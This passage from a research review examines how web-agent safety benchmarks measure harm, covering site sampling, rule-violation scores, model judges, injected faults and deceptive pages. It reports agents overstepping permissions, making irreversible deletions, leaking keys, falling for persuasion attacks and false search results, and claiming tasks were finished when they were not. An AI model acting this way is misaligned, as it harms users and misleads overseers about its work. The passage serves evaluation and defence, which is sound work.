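A random sample can still give the wrong answer if the list it comes from doesn't represent the websites being studied. In Common Crawl, 54.7% of hosts had at least one incorrect header. Random samples from Tranco settled about 16.5 points below that, and the largest gap was 19.6 points. There is no simple correction, because which list has the higher rate depends on the problem. One type of incorrect header appeared on 16.4% of Common Crawl hosts and 0.4% of Tranco domains, but missing or faulty protection against injected content was more common on Tranco (24.0%) than on Common Crawl (14.7%).

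The gap between the lists is probably smaller than it looks. About 64,000 of the 500,000 Tranco domains had no working address, and the published rates include them as sites without a problem. Excluding them raises the overall Tranco rate from 39% to about 45%, still about ten points below the Common Crawl rate. The researchers also visited the Tranco sites with a live browser but used an archive for the others, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

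Researchers usually don't know in advance how common a problem is. When they don't, Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with a random pilot of 1–2% of the list and then doubling the sample. In their trials, they stopped once the estimate had changed by less than 5% of its value since the previous round and its 95% confidence interval extended less than 5% on either side. For faulty cookie settings, which affect 23% of the Tranco domains, they stopped after sampling 4% of the list. For a setting that is wrong on only 0.6% of the domains, they typically needed to sample 64%. When they limited the list to the top 100,000 domains, they had to sample all of them to measure the same rare problem.

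### What carries over to agents

If an agent's failures depend on how popular a site is, testing it on popular sites gives a biased estimate of its failure rate across the web, and adding more popular sites won't remove the bias. A random sample from a popularity list is also weak evidence about sites that aren't on the list.

The sizes of the errors don't carry over to agents, because Zhang and colleagues measured how websites are built, and there is no reason to expect an agent's mistakes to follow the same pattern down the ranking. An agent may easily use a site with faulty security but struggle with a confusing checkout page on a secure one. Agents' mistakes could vary with a site's popularity more or less than security settings do.

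Measuring an agent also takes more work per site than checking a security header, which a program can read in one visit. A tester has to think of a task that makes sense on the site and may have to run it several times. Many hosts in Common Crawl would be useless, since an agent can do little damage on a static page. The ideal list would contain only sites where an agent could spend money, change an account or disclose information, and testers would first have to compile it.

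The stopping rule is also impractical for rare failures. To estimate a rate to within 5% of its value, a tester needs to see roughly 1,500 failures. If the agent takes a catastrophic action in one run out of 10,000, the tester needs about 15 million runs. The rule requires an estimate above zero, so testing would never end if the agent never failed.

A random pilot is still a good idea for planning the main test. Testers could use it to find out what share of sites are reachable, require a login, or have anything at stake. A one per cent sample of the Tranco list that Zhang and colleagues used would be 5,000 sites, about six times as many as *WebRetriever* covers.

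### Why testers use so few sites

Live sites change, which makes results hard to reproduce. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web about two years after its release, 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports results on only 536 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because the others were outdated or impossible to complete from the researchers' network. It warns that these scores aren't comparable with scores on the full set. The more live sites a benchmark uses, the more tasks its maintainers have to check and replace.

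A copy of a website stays the same, but a faithful copy of a modern site is difficult to build and can also break. *WAREX* ran 660 of WebArena's tasks and left out those on the map service because of trouble setting it up.

Side effects are a more serious obstacle for safety tests. A tester can't let an agent place hundreds of real orders or cancel real medical appointments to see how often it gets them wrong. *ClawBench* (2026) has the agent fill in forms on live sites but uses software to block the final request that would make the action irreversible. Testers can therefore follow a purchase on a real shop almost to the end. But the block is specific to the task, so if an agent that was supposed to buy a train ticket cancelled an existing booking instead, the cancellation might go through. Unexpected actions of this kind are among those a safety test most needs to find.

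Logins also make sites harder to test, since the tester needs an account on each one and has to fill it with realistic contents. An agent can't delete emails by mistake if the mailbox is empty, for example. The security researchers' crawl also under-represents pages behind a login, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Some sites also block automated visitors. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent several automated browsers to 2,000 popular sites. Depending on the setup, 5.3–8.1% of landing pages blocked agents. *Back to Basics* dropped a similar share of Online-Mind2Web's sites, nine of 136, because they blocked the researchers' network.

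Blocking also depends on the software that controls the browser. On sites where Sakib and colleagues recorded at least six pages, a standard automated browser that followed links without an AI model was refused on 0.2% of landing pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages. The agents had no such increase. Human volunteers were refused on 3.0% of landing pages, and agents on 3.5% of the same pages. These figures count only explicit refusals, so the true rate of blocking is higher. Even so, blocking on this scale might justify leaving out a tenth of a sample, but it can't explain why a benchmark has 15 sites when it could have a thousand.

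Blocking biases the sample. A site that blocks a university's network might allow an agent that runs in a customer's browser, so users' agents may visit sites that testers never see. If banks and ticket sellers have stronger defences than blogs, which seems likely, the missing sites will also tend to be ones where mistakes are expensive.

Running the agents is also expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists one agent that cost $171 for the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web and another that cost $1,610, or 57 cents and $5.37 per task. At those prices, the three million runs without a failure needed to bound a failure rate at one in a million would cost between $1.7 million and $16 million.

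However, a thousand runs on a thousand sites use about as much computing as a thousand runs on ten sites, and they provide more independent evidence. The extra work in a broad test is mainly writing tasks and judging results. Trabucco and colleagues found that when people wrote tasks for less popular sites, only 40% of the tasks were feasible, because the writers didn't know the sites. When language models wrote tasks for the same sites, over 80% were feasible. The team's pipeline processed a million sites in 14 hours on 16 graphics processors, so writing tasks is no longer a strong reason to stay with popular sites.

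### Do popular sites cover most use?

Benchmark makers can reasonably reply that most people will use agents on popular sites. The best available data partly supports them. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. They classified all the agent requests that 100,000 randomly chosen users made between July and October 2025. Google Docs accounted for 12% of requests, email services for 11%, LinkedIn for 9%, YouTube for 7% and Amazon for 3.5%. Together these made up 43%, and the top 16 sites or groups of sites made up 64%.

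That is more concentrated than ordinary browsing, where the top six sites account for a quarter of page loads on Windows. The comparison is rough, because requests and page loads are different units and Yang and colleagues combined all email services into one entry. Still, there is no sign in the data that these users sent agents to obscure sites more often than they visited such sites themselves. Most of the authors worked for Perplexity, and the users were early adopters, who may differ from later ones. The study also left out business customers, whose agents might spend much of their time on internal or specialist software.

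The concentration varies widely by type of task. The top five sites received 97% of requests about music and videos, but only 37% for project management, 35% for buying services and 28% for account management, which includes registering for accounts and changing their settings. Agents therefore seem to reach the long tail most often when they manage accounts or buy services, and rarely for music and videos.

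More recent figures come from HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection and sees the traffic on its customers' sites. In April 2026, 46% of the agent traffic it recorded was on media sites, 38% on online shops and 14% on travel sites. In July, 76% of agent activity consisted of searching, reading articles and browsing products, while 2.6% involved checkout or payment. By August, checkout and payment had fallen to 2.1%, but the share involving user accounts had risen from 6.4% to 7.1%. The figures don't cover what agents do in Google Docs or private email unless those services are customers of the company. They suggest that a test that weights all activity equally would consist mainly of harmless lookups.

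The defence works reasonably well for success rates. Suppose a benchmark covers the sites that receive 64% of requests, and an agent completes 90% of tasks there and 80% elsewhere. Its overall success rate is 86.4%, less than four points below the benchmark's figure. Now suppose the agent takes a catastrophic action once in 100,000 runs on the tested sites and once in 1,000 elsewhere. The overall rate is then about 37 times the measured one. A small share of use can account for most of the rare failures, so a benchmark can cover most visits and still greatly underestimate how often those failures happen.

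Even on the most popular sites, benchmarks leave out much of what people ask agents to do. About a third of the requests in Yang and colleagues' data involved Google Docs, email services and LinkedIn, where an agent usually works inside the user's account. The tasks in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web mostly involve finding public information, so an agent could score perfectly on both without being tested on mistakes such as sending an email to the wrong person.

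## Harmful actions measured on ordinary websites

Web agents can also do harm on sites that weren't set up to mislead them. On some benchmarks, they do harm in as many as 75% of runs. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the benchmarks' makers choose or write tasks in which harm is likely. Most benchmarks also count a small breach of the rules the same as a serious loss.

### Completing tasks within the rules

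*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) attaches 3,057 written rules, about eight per task, to 375 office tasks in three business applications. A rule might require the agent to ask before deleting a customer's record, to stay out of financial reports, or not to make up a bank account number.

The plain completion rate gives the agent a point for every task it finishes. A stricter score, completion under policy (CuP), gives the point only if the agent also broke no rules:

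CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0]

Here T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent finished task t and 0 if not, and Vₜ is the number of times it broke a rule. The last term is 1 if it broke none and 0 otherwise.

Three agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed.

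About 70% of the violations were of rules about asking for consent or keeping strictly to the instructions. The software checks for consent by comparing the agent's question with a required wording. An agent that deletes the right record without asking scores zero, the same as one that deletes the wrong record. The 38% figure measures how often agents overstep their permissions, but not how much damage they do.

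*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) defines damage more narrowly in a benchmark of 20 customer-service and IT tasks. A run counts as damaging only if the agent makes an irreversible change outside the scope of the task. A wrong result that the agent had permission to produce counts as a failed task. Deletions and outgoing messages count as irreversible, as do some changes that the software could undo. For example, if an agent marks a proposed change as approved without the approval board's consent, someone can reset the field, but the change has still gone ahead without authorisation.

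An agent may do damage on one attempt and not on the next. If it does damage in one out of five runs of a task, a test that runs the task once will miss the problem 80% of the time. Levy and colleagues found similar inconsistency in their agents, which completed only 2–5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts.

### Agents that fail before they can do harm

The agent with the smallest gap between the two scores in ST-WebAgentBench was also the weakest. It completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% within the rules. Levy and colleagues attribute the small gap to the agent rarely reaching the pages where the rules applied. An agent that gets stuck before reaching those pages can therefore appear safe.

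Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, therefore report task completion and safety together. They had GPT-5 rewrite existing tasks so that a careless agent might cause one of nine types of harm, such as leaking private data or losing money, while the request itself stayed innocent. The web tasks use copies of a shop, its management system and a forum. An agent running GPT-5 had these results:

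| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Did not complete it | 15.4% | 60.0% |

These percentages are consistent with 415 runs, 311 of them unsafe. Four out of five runs that failed the task were also unsafe, so failure gave little protection. On a simulated phone, by contrast, the GPT-5 agent was safe in 68% of runs. Li, Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to agents rarely reaching the risky step.

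*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) instead excludes runs in which the agent never reached the danger. Its 356 tasks give an agent a browser, a command line, files and a chat tool for talking to simulated colleagues, some of whom try to manipulate it. After each run, a script checks the files, databases and websites for a specific harm, such as the deletion of a file that the agent should have protected. A second language model, the judge, also reads the agent's reasoning and actions and counts unsafe attempts that failed.

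According to the judge, 35–49% of tasks ended before the agent reached the risky point. These are the unsafe rates among the others for four of the seven models:

| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the script |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |

The two methods rank the models in nearly opposite orders, probably because the newer models attempted fewer unsafe actions but succeeded at more of them. The script's figure is closer to the harm that users would suffer, while the judge's figure better indicates the harm a later version might cause if it attempted unsafe actions as often but succeeded more often.

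### Harmless requests that end in harm

In some of these tasks, the request is harmless and no colleague tries to manipulate the agent. Agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of them, depending on the model. The danger is usually that an easy shortcut is unsafe. For example, a GPT-4o agent wrote a secret access key directly into a project's code, which was the quickest way to make the program work.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched systematically for harmless requests that lead an agent to cause harm on a desktop computer. They started with 66 ordinary tasks. A language model thought of a harm that could plausibly occur during each task and reworded the request slightly to make it more likely. Other models checked that the new wording was realistic and didn't ask for the harm. If the agent still behaved safely, the program revised the wording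 based on what the agent had done and tried again, up to ten times.

In one example, the agent was asked to set up a restricted account and allowed password logins across the whole machine. Vague requests to clean up files led to overly broad deletions.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the search produced harm from about 86% of 120 starting points. This is the success rate of a determined search, and users would meet such harm far less often. For two other agents, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. When GPT-5 revised the requests, the search still succeeded from 61–82% of the starting points. The researchers also excluded simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", so the results omit some of the accidents that matter on unfamiliar websites.

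*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) pairs harmless instructions with dangerous situations, including phishing and risky financial decisions. It runs each agent three times per task and counts the task if the agent went ahead without refusing in at least one run. Open models running as stand-alone agents went ahead on every task, while Claude models refused much more often. Counting this way raises the rate. An agent that goes ahead half the time, independently on each run, would be counted on 87.5% of tasks.

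In the benchmarks described so far, an agent can usually recognise the danger from one thing on the screen. In *SEAM* (2026), the agent has to combine two facts that are harmless on their own. For example, one page might show a guest's allergy and another the ingredients of a dish. *SEAM* does not compare its rate of harmful actions with those of other benchmarks, because the types of harm differ. The same caution applies to all the rates in this section.

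### Grading actions by severity

WebGuard, the dataset of 4,939 actions on 193 live sites, is one of the few that grade severity. Zheng and colleagues define three levels:

- SAFE actions have only trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible consequences, may affect other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are sending an email and deleting an account.

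The annotators labelled 1,108 actions HIGH. The label covers much more than catastrophic actions, including posting a review and booking a test drive. It applies even to actions the user asked for, such as sending an email, because it is meant to determine when an agent should stop for approval.

Models from 2024 and 2025 were bad at predicting these labels. On the 15 long-tail sites, models without special training chose the right label for 27–57% of actions. They recognised 14–64% of HIGH actions, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, recognised about 30%.

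Zheng and colleagues then trained a small model on WebGuard's other sites. Its accuracy on the long-tail sites rose from 27% to 85%, and its recall on HIGH actions from 14% to 86%. It did about as well on these sites as on familiar ones (83%), but recognised only 67% of HIGH actions on social and entertainment sites, two categories missing from its training data. Unfamiliar types of site may therefore be a bigger problem than obscure sites.

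However, the long-tail result is based on few actions. Nearly all the recall figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests that only 50 of the 143 long-tail actions were HIGH. If the trained model recognised 43 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 74% to 93%, and it should be wider because the actions come from only 15 sites.

A model can also easily get high recall by flagging too many actions. When shown screenshots, GPT-4o-mini recognised 64% of the HIGH actions on long-tail sites but only 9% of the LOW ones. Models often rated a "Checkout" button HIGH even though clicking it only opened the next page. If an agent paused at every such button, its user would soon start approving actions without looking.

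WebGuard doesn't test whether an agent would take a risky action. *OSGuard* (2026) tests safety monitors on single actions and then again while an agent carries out a harmless task. It also checks the final state for "unsafe completion", where the agent reaches the user's goal but causes harm in the process.

### Misuse is a different quantity

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents carry out harmful requests. It paired 250 harmful tasks with 250 similar safe ones. One harmful task is to threaten to cancel a customer's order unless the customer sends $50.

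The paper gives two figures for the share of harmful tasks GPT-4o completed: 34.7% in the abstract and 22.8% in the conclusion. The lower figure equals 57 of 250 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 250 gives the higher figure, but 52 out of 150 does. Tur and colleagues wrote 150 of the harmful tasks by hand, so the higher figure probably comes from a model judge's ratings of those 150. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

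SafeArena's four risk levels record whether the agent refused at once, refused later, tried and failed, or succeeded. They don't grade the harm, so looking up the price of psychedelics in a shop counts as much as a threat to a customer.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on harmful requests. GPT-5 was generally safer than GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

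Sonnet 3.7's results also show why a misuse score can't be used to judge how often a model causes accidents. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that it behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user, their lowest rate for such tasks, and in 86% of tasks with a harmless request, their highest rate for those. Training the model to refuse harmful requests evidently did little to make it careful when carrying out harmless ones.

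### What final outcomes hide

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built WebStep, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites that record every meaningful step, such as opening an item or applying a filter. The records separate two abilities, finding the right item and then doing the right thing with it:

| Agent | Completed the task | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding the item |
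|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Fara | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The three small agents have similar success rates, but UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl and makes more mistakes afterwards. Fara tends to take the final action before it has gathered enough information.

That habit matters for safety. Many WebStep tasks include decoys that look like the right item in a list and differ only in details shown on their own page, such as the seller or delivery terms. On a real shopping site, an agent that acts too early could buy a decoy, while one that keeps searching only wastes time, yet both would score zero on completion. WebStep doesn't measure harm, but a safety benchmark could use the same records to count how often an agent takes a final action on the wrong item.

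A check of the final state can also miss harm that occurred earlier. In BeSafe-Bench's tests of simulated household robots, Li, Lin and colleagues scored safety conditions that applied during the task separately from those that applied at its end. One model met 74% of the end conditions but only 9% of those during the task. A web agent could similarly make a private file public for a minute and then reverse the setting. Somebody might have copied the file in that time, but the final state would look fine.

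### How many events the percentages rest on

The table shows what each study counts. Where a paper gives only percentages, the number of events is a calculation from them.

| Study | Unit | Is severity graded? | Events behind the main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench | Task | No | About 100 completed tasks with a violation, over three agents |
| WebGuard | Action | Yes, three levels | 1,108 HIGH actions, about 50 of them on long-tail sites |
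| BeSafe-Bench, web tasks | Task | No | 311 unsafe runs by the GPT-5 agent |
| OpenAgentSafety | Task | No | About 105 to 145 unsafe runs per model |
| SafeArena | Task | No, only how far the agent went | 57 harmful tasks completed by GPT-4o |
| WebStep | Task and step | No | None, because it measures errors |
| Jones and colleagues | Starting point of a search | Yes, six levels | About 18 high or critical harms from Claude Opus 4.5, five of them critical |

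None of these studies reports the share of websites on which an agent does harm. The web tests that run agents use between three and ten sites, so many of the harmful actions they record may share a cause.

Harms also become much rarer as severity rises. Jones and colleagues recorded harm from about 103 of 120 starting points, but only five harms were critical. Their search was designed to find severe cases, so an ordinary test of the same size would probably find no critical harms.

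### How reliable model judges are

Many of these counts depend on a language model deciding whether a run was harmful, and the judges' accuracy varies a great deal.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had two experts label a random sample of GPT-4o's runs. Among the runs that reached the risky point, the experts rated 90% unsafe and the judge, GPT-4.1, rated 45% unsafe, so the judge missed at least half of the unsafe runs. It often missed cases in which the agent did something unsafe without first saying it would. It also treated superficial errors, such as a failed login, as the end of the task. The script caught some of these misses. In 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, the judge rated the run safe but the script found harm.

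Jones and colleagues' judge erred in the other direction, by over-reporting harm. In 30 of the most severe operating-system cases, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in 28, but human reviewers confirmed only 17. Over a larger sample, people confirmed the judge's verdict on 79.5% of the runs it had flagged and 98% of those it had passed. They applied a strict standard, also requiring the judge to have understood the user's intent and the agent's reasoning.

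Other judges did better. The one in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* agreed with experts on 97.6% of 250 runs. SafeArena's judge also agreed closely with people, but Tur and colleagues measured this only on runs where both human annotators gave the same rating, which excludes the hardest cases. Judges probably do best when the harm is explicit and belongs to a known category.

In BeSafe-Bench, GPT-5 rewrote the tasks, ran the web agents and judged the results. The judge's instructions name the expected risk and how it might arise, which could make the judge more likely to find it. Li, Lin and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that model judges are accurate.

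Scripts avoid some of these errors but detect only harm their authors anticipated. Tur and colleagues give the example of an agent that posts a harmful message on a different site from the one the script checks.

For rare failures, false alarms are mainly a cost. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs would produce about 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs, and people could review them all. Missed cases are worse, because nobody looks at the runs that the judge passed. Suppose the judge catches a share s of catastrophic actions, whose true rate is p. The chance that it flags a catastrophic action in any one run is then sp. If it flags nothing in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on sp is about 3/n, so the limit on p is

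p ≤ 3/(sn)

With 3,000 runs and a perfect judge, the limit is 0.1%. If the judge misses half of the catastrophic actions, the limit is 0.2%.

A tester therefore needs to know s for catastrophic actions specifically, which requires real examples to show the judge. Jones and colleagues' search drew five critical harms from Claude Opus 4.5, which would be too few. Even if the judge caught all five, the 95% lower limit on s would be 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, so the judge might still miss nearly half of catastrophic actions.

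## Tests on altered and generated websites

A fixed set of websites contains only the conditions its makers happened to include. It is unlikely to have a server that fails halfway through a booking, or a page that confirms a change without saving it. Testers can produce such conditions by altering existing sites or generating new ones. Agents do much worse under these conditions, but it is less clear how often they would fail the same way on real websites.

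### Adding faults to existing sites

*WAREX* uses a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the website and can change what passes between them. Testers don't have to modify the agent or the benchmark, so the method works even on live sites. *WAREX* tests agents on three faults that a person would usually handle by reloading the page: a network error (a ten-second delay and an error page), a server error, and slow-loading scripts that leave buttons missing or broken.

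The table gives success rates for GPT-4o agents with and without an instruction to refresh the page after an error. REAL is a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular sites.

| | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
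| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

Slow scripts had less consistent effects, and on WebVoyager the success rate even rose slightly.

On WebVoyager, adding one instruction reversed nearly all of the drop, so most of it came from an omission that any developer could fix. On WebArena, a network error made the agent stop after about three steps instead of 13, usually because it reported the task as impossible. Giving up is mostly safe. An agent that keeps going is more dangerous because it might, for example, pay again when the confirmation page fails to load. A fall in the success rate doesn't show how often agents do this.

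Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, cover more faults and check what the agent actually changed. They ran 519 tasks twice on seven imitation websites, once normally and once with a fault. A run passes only if the site's stored data shows every required change and no change to protected data. The faults act at four points:

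- **Content:** before the task starts, the tester adds decoy records, phishing emails or plausible wrong answers.
- **Server state:** the tester scrambles timestamps, hides a label or corrupts a field.
- **Network:** requests fail or slow down, return outdated data, or appear to succeed when the server has discarded the change.
- **Page:** the browser ignores a click, mislabels a field or covers part of the page.

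The average pass rate of six agents fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The pass rate of people attempting 140 of the tasks for the first time fell from 76.4% to 66.4%. In three quarters of the agents' failures, the agent said it had finished although a required change was missing. When the server falsely reported success, agents failed 70% of 504 runs, though they could have caught the problem by reloading the page and checking.

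The six agents rank in the same order with and without faults, so testing with faults does little to help someone choose between them. It does reveal a weakness that all six share.

An unnoticed failure can do harm, for instance if a patient wrongly believes that a prescription request has gone through. Other faults could lead an agent to take a harmful action. *PrimBench*, which appears to document the same benchmark, lists one that moves a submitted date by a day and another that submits a form twice if the agent clicks again too soon. The overall pass rates combine these faults with harmless ones, so they don't show how often agents make harmful mistakes.

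### Generating whole websites

A tester who generates a website controls its content as well as its faults. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, automate the whole process with language models:

1. **Plan.** One model drafts a task, the pages it needs and a solution, at a setting that encourages variety. A second model checks the logic and rewrites at least 30–50% of the draft.
2. **Generate.** An agent collects text, images and product data from real sites, borrows from their designs and builds working pages. The site runs entirely in the browser, without a server. The agent encrypts the answers so that a tested agent can't read them in the code.
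3. **Refine.** Another agent repairs defects and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.
4. **Check.** A final agent follows the planned solution in a real browser. The task survives only if it produces the expected answer within 50 actions.

In one example, a user wants to book a wedding venue for 80 guests on a date when prices are low and the white roses are in bloom. The first model's draft required the agent to compare a price calendar with a flowering chart, and the total came to $10,300. The second model changed the prices and added more price bands, booked dates and a 10% service fee. The new total was $11,440.

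The pipeline produced 1,260 tasks, of which 934 passed the final check. The best agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, completed 75.9% of them.

Only 13 of the 934 tasks involve an irreversible action without an obvious warning. Gemini 3 Pro completed three of them, compared with 80.6% of the tasks in the lowest risk category, but 13 tasks are too few to estimate a rate. Yuan and colleagues argue that such actions are rare on real websites, but they base this on how seldom the planning model wrote them, not on a survey of the web. A tester can set the pipeline to produce only high-risk tasks, which would be more useful for safety testing than the published mix.

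The final check may also remove sites that belong in a safety test. It rejected 36% of the tasks in the shopping and other consumer services category, a higher share than in any other category. Many of these tasks were presumably impossible, but some may have been on sites that agents find hard to operate. The benchmark also grades only the final answer, so an agent could pass even if it bought the wrong item before reaching the right answer.

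In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to generate four miniature internets about invented laws, organisations and events, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Agents then answered the remaining 587 questions both with ordinary search results and with one false article at the top of the first results page. The true articles were still available, and several of them supported the right answer.

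| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

When the sources disagreed, GPT-5 made 6.6 search or reading calls per question, barely more than the 6.5 it made otherwise. On a sample of 50 questions, people's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Each question came up in both conditions, so some people may have remembered an answer.

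These agents could only search and read, so they could not do damage. But an agent that looks up a fee or a payment address this way might then send money based on the false answer.

### Misleading shops, pop-ups and consent requests

Generated pages also let testers measure how often a deceptive design works. Cuvin and colleagues' benchmark has 600 generated tasks, each with a page containing a dark pattern and a copy of the page without it. Human reviewers discarded almost 70% of the generated tasks because they were unsolvable, redundant or badly made.

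The results depended heavily on the type of design. Hidden fees and pre-selected extras worked in 50–86% of agent runs, depending on the agent, and in 55% of human attempts, so buying through the best agent would have been about as risky as buying directly. Designs that force an unwanted step, such as accepting all cookies or creating an account, worked in 46–72% of agent runs and 34% of human attempts. The gap was much wider for claims about what other customers are doing, which influenced agents in 60–94% of runs and people in only 18% of attempts.

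In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o, on 500 generated tasks that used an attack they call AgentBait. The attack pages combine a form of persuasion, such as false urgency or a forged identity, with a harmful goal. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, with little difference between frameworks (62.6% to 72.0%). Agents granted unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of the relevant runs but disclosed sensitive data, such as card numbers, in 56.4%. The model refused explicit requests for sensitive data more often than requests for permissions.

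Persuasion may explain less of this than the headline suggests. In a follow-up on one course-registration task, agents did what the attacker wanted in 55% of runs without any added persuasion, so many of them apparently fill in whatever fields a form contains. Wording that presented the step as part of the registration raised the rate to 78%.

*Don't Click That* reports much lower rates. Its benchmark has 910 normal samples and 497 deceptive ones, of which 200 come from real websites and 297 from automated generation. The researchers ran three small models on 200 tasks:

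| Model | Completed the task | Fell for the deception | Share deceived, among runs with either outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5% | 2.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5% | 4.0% | 30% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5% | 23.5% | 35% |

The two weaker models look safe mainly because they rarely clicked on anything relevant. The last column, calculated from the other two, leaves out runs with no relevant click, and the models differ much less there. Adding a second model to vet each click cut the deception rate to 2.5% or less for all three models.

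*Don't Click That* attributes the remaining gap between its results and those of Cuvin and colleagues partly to exposure. An agent that goes straight to the right button may never encounter the deceptive one, whereas Cuvin and colleagues' tasks make that encounter hard to avoid. Ersoy and colleagues' result, which *Don't Click That* cites, falls between the two, with a single dark pattern diverting agents in 41% of cases. The rate was far higher in WAREX, which placed a fake prize pop-up in the 112 REAL tasks and found that GPT-4o clicked on it in 109.

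The rates range from 2% to 97% and depend on the design, the agent's competence and how hard the page is to avoid, so no single rate gives the general chance that a web agent falls for a deceptive page. The rates also apply only to pages that are deceptive.

### Are generated sites too unlike real ones?

An agent may fail on a generated site because of oddities that no real site has. The results of *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) make this a serious concern. The researchers generated ten websites and altered each in six ways. Even on the unaltered sites, agents took 49–80 steps per task and reached only 43–61% of the checkpoints. Computer science students reached all of them in an average of seven steps.

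The largest drop came from making items open only on a double click, with no explanation. The share of checkpoints that OpenAI's o4-mini reached fell from 61.4% to 33.7%. Very few websites work like that, so users may never see most of this loss. Cluttered page code, which is common on real sites, lowered the same model's share by only 3.5 points.

Tests with people and with unaltered pages answer part of the objection. If people can finish the task, it is possible, and if agents succeed once the tester removes the deceptive element, that element caused the failure. On Cuvin and colleagues' pages without deceptive elements, for example, agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks. But neither kind of test measures how often the fault occurs, and it may be very rare.

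Testers could address this by measuring how often real sites have pop-ups, missing markup or failed saves, and generating sites with the same frequencies. None of these studies did so. WAREX took its faults from research published between 2005 and 2011, which shows that they were common then. Yin and colleagues require every fault to correspond to a real type of failure, but not to be as common in the test as on the web. In about one in six of their runs with a fault, the server falsely reports success. If real servers do this once in 10,000 requests, the average drop they report greatly overstates what users would experience. Estimating a rate for actual use from such tests requires the real frequencies and a method for combining them, which is a separate problem.

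Another check is to repeat the test on real pages. Wu and colleagues copied pages from 26 sites and added their pop-ups, making 104 test pages. They describe the sites as a sample from WebVoyager, which has only 15, so the source of the rest is unclear. The attacks succeeded 12.4% less often than on generated pages, which Wu and colleagues attribute to agents getting lost or crashing on more complex pages. Excluding those failures, the success rate exceeded 70% for every framework, and the same calculation for the generated pages gives about 74%.

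This agreement is weaker than it looks, because on the real pages Wu and colleagues used only the most effective forms of persuasion and the goals that agents most often carried out. The matching figure for generated pages is therefore probably above 74%. The deceptive pop-ups were also artificial, so the experiment shows that the attack works in more realistic surroundings, but not that deceptions already on the web work as well.

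Cuvin and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they also tested 100 archived pages with the real sites' own dark patterns. Almost half of those patterns were hidden or pre-selected costs, compared with 15% in the generated set. The middle column below shows the generated results recalculated with the same mix of patterns as the archived pages.

| Agent | Generated pages | Generated pages, same mix as archived | Archived real pages |
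|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 77.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 40.2% | 33.4% |

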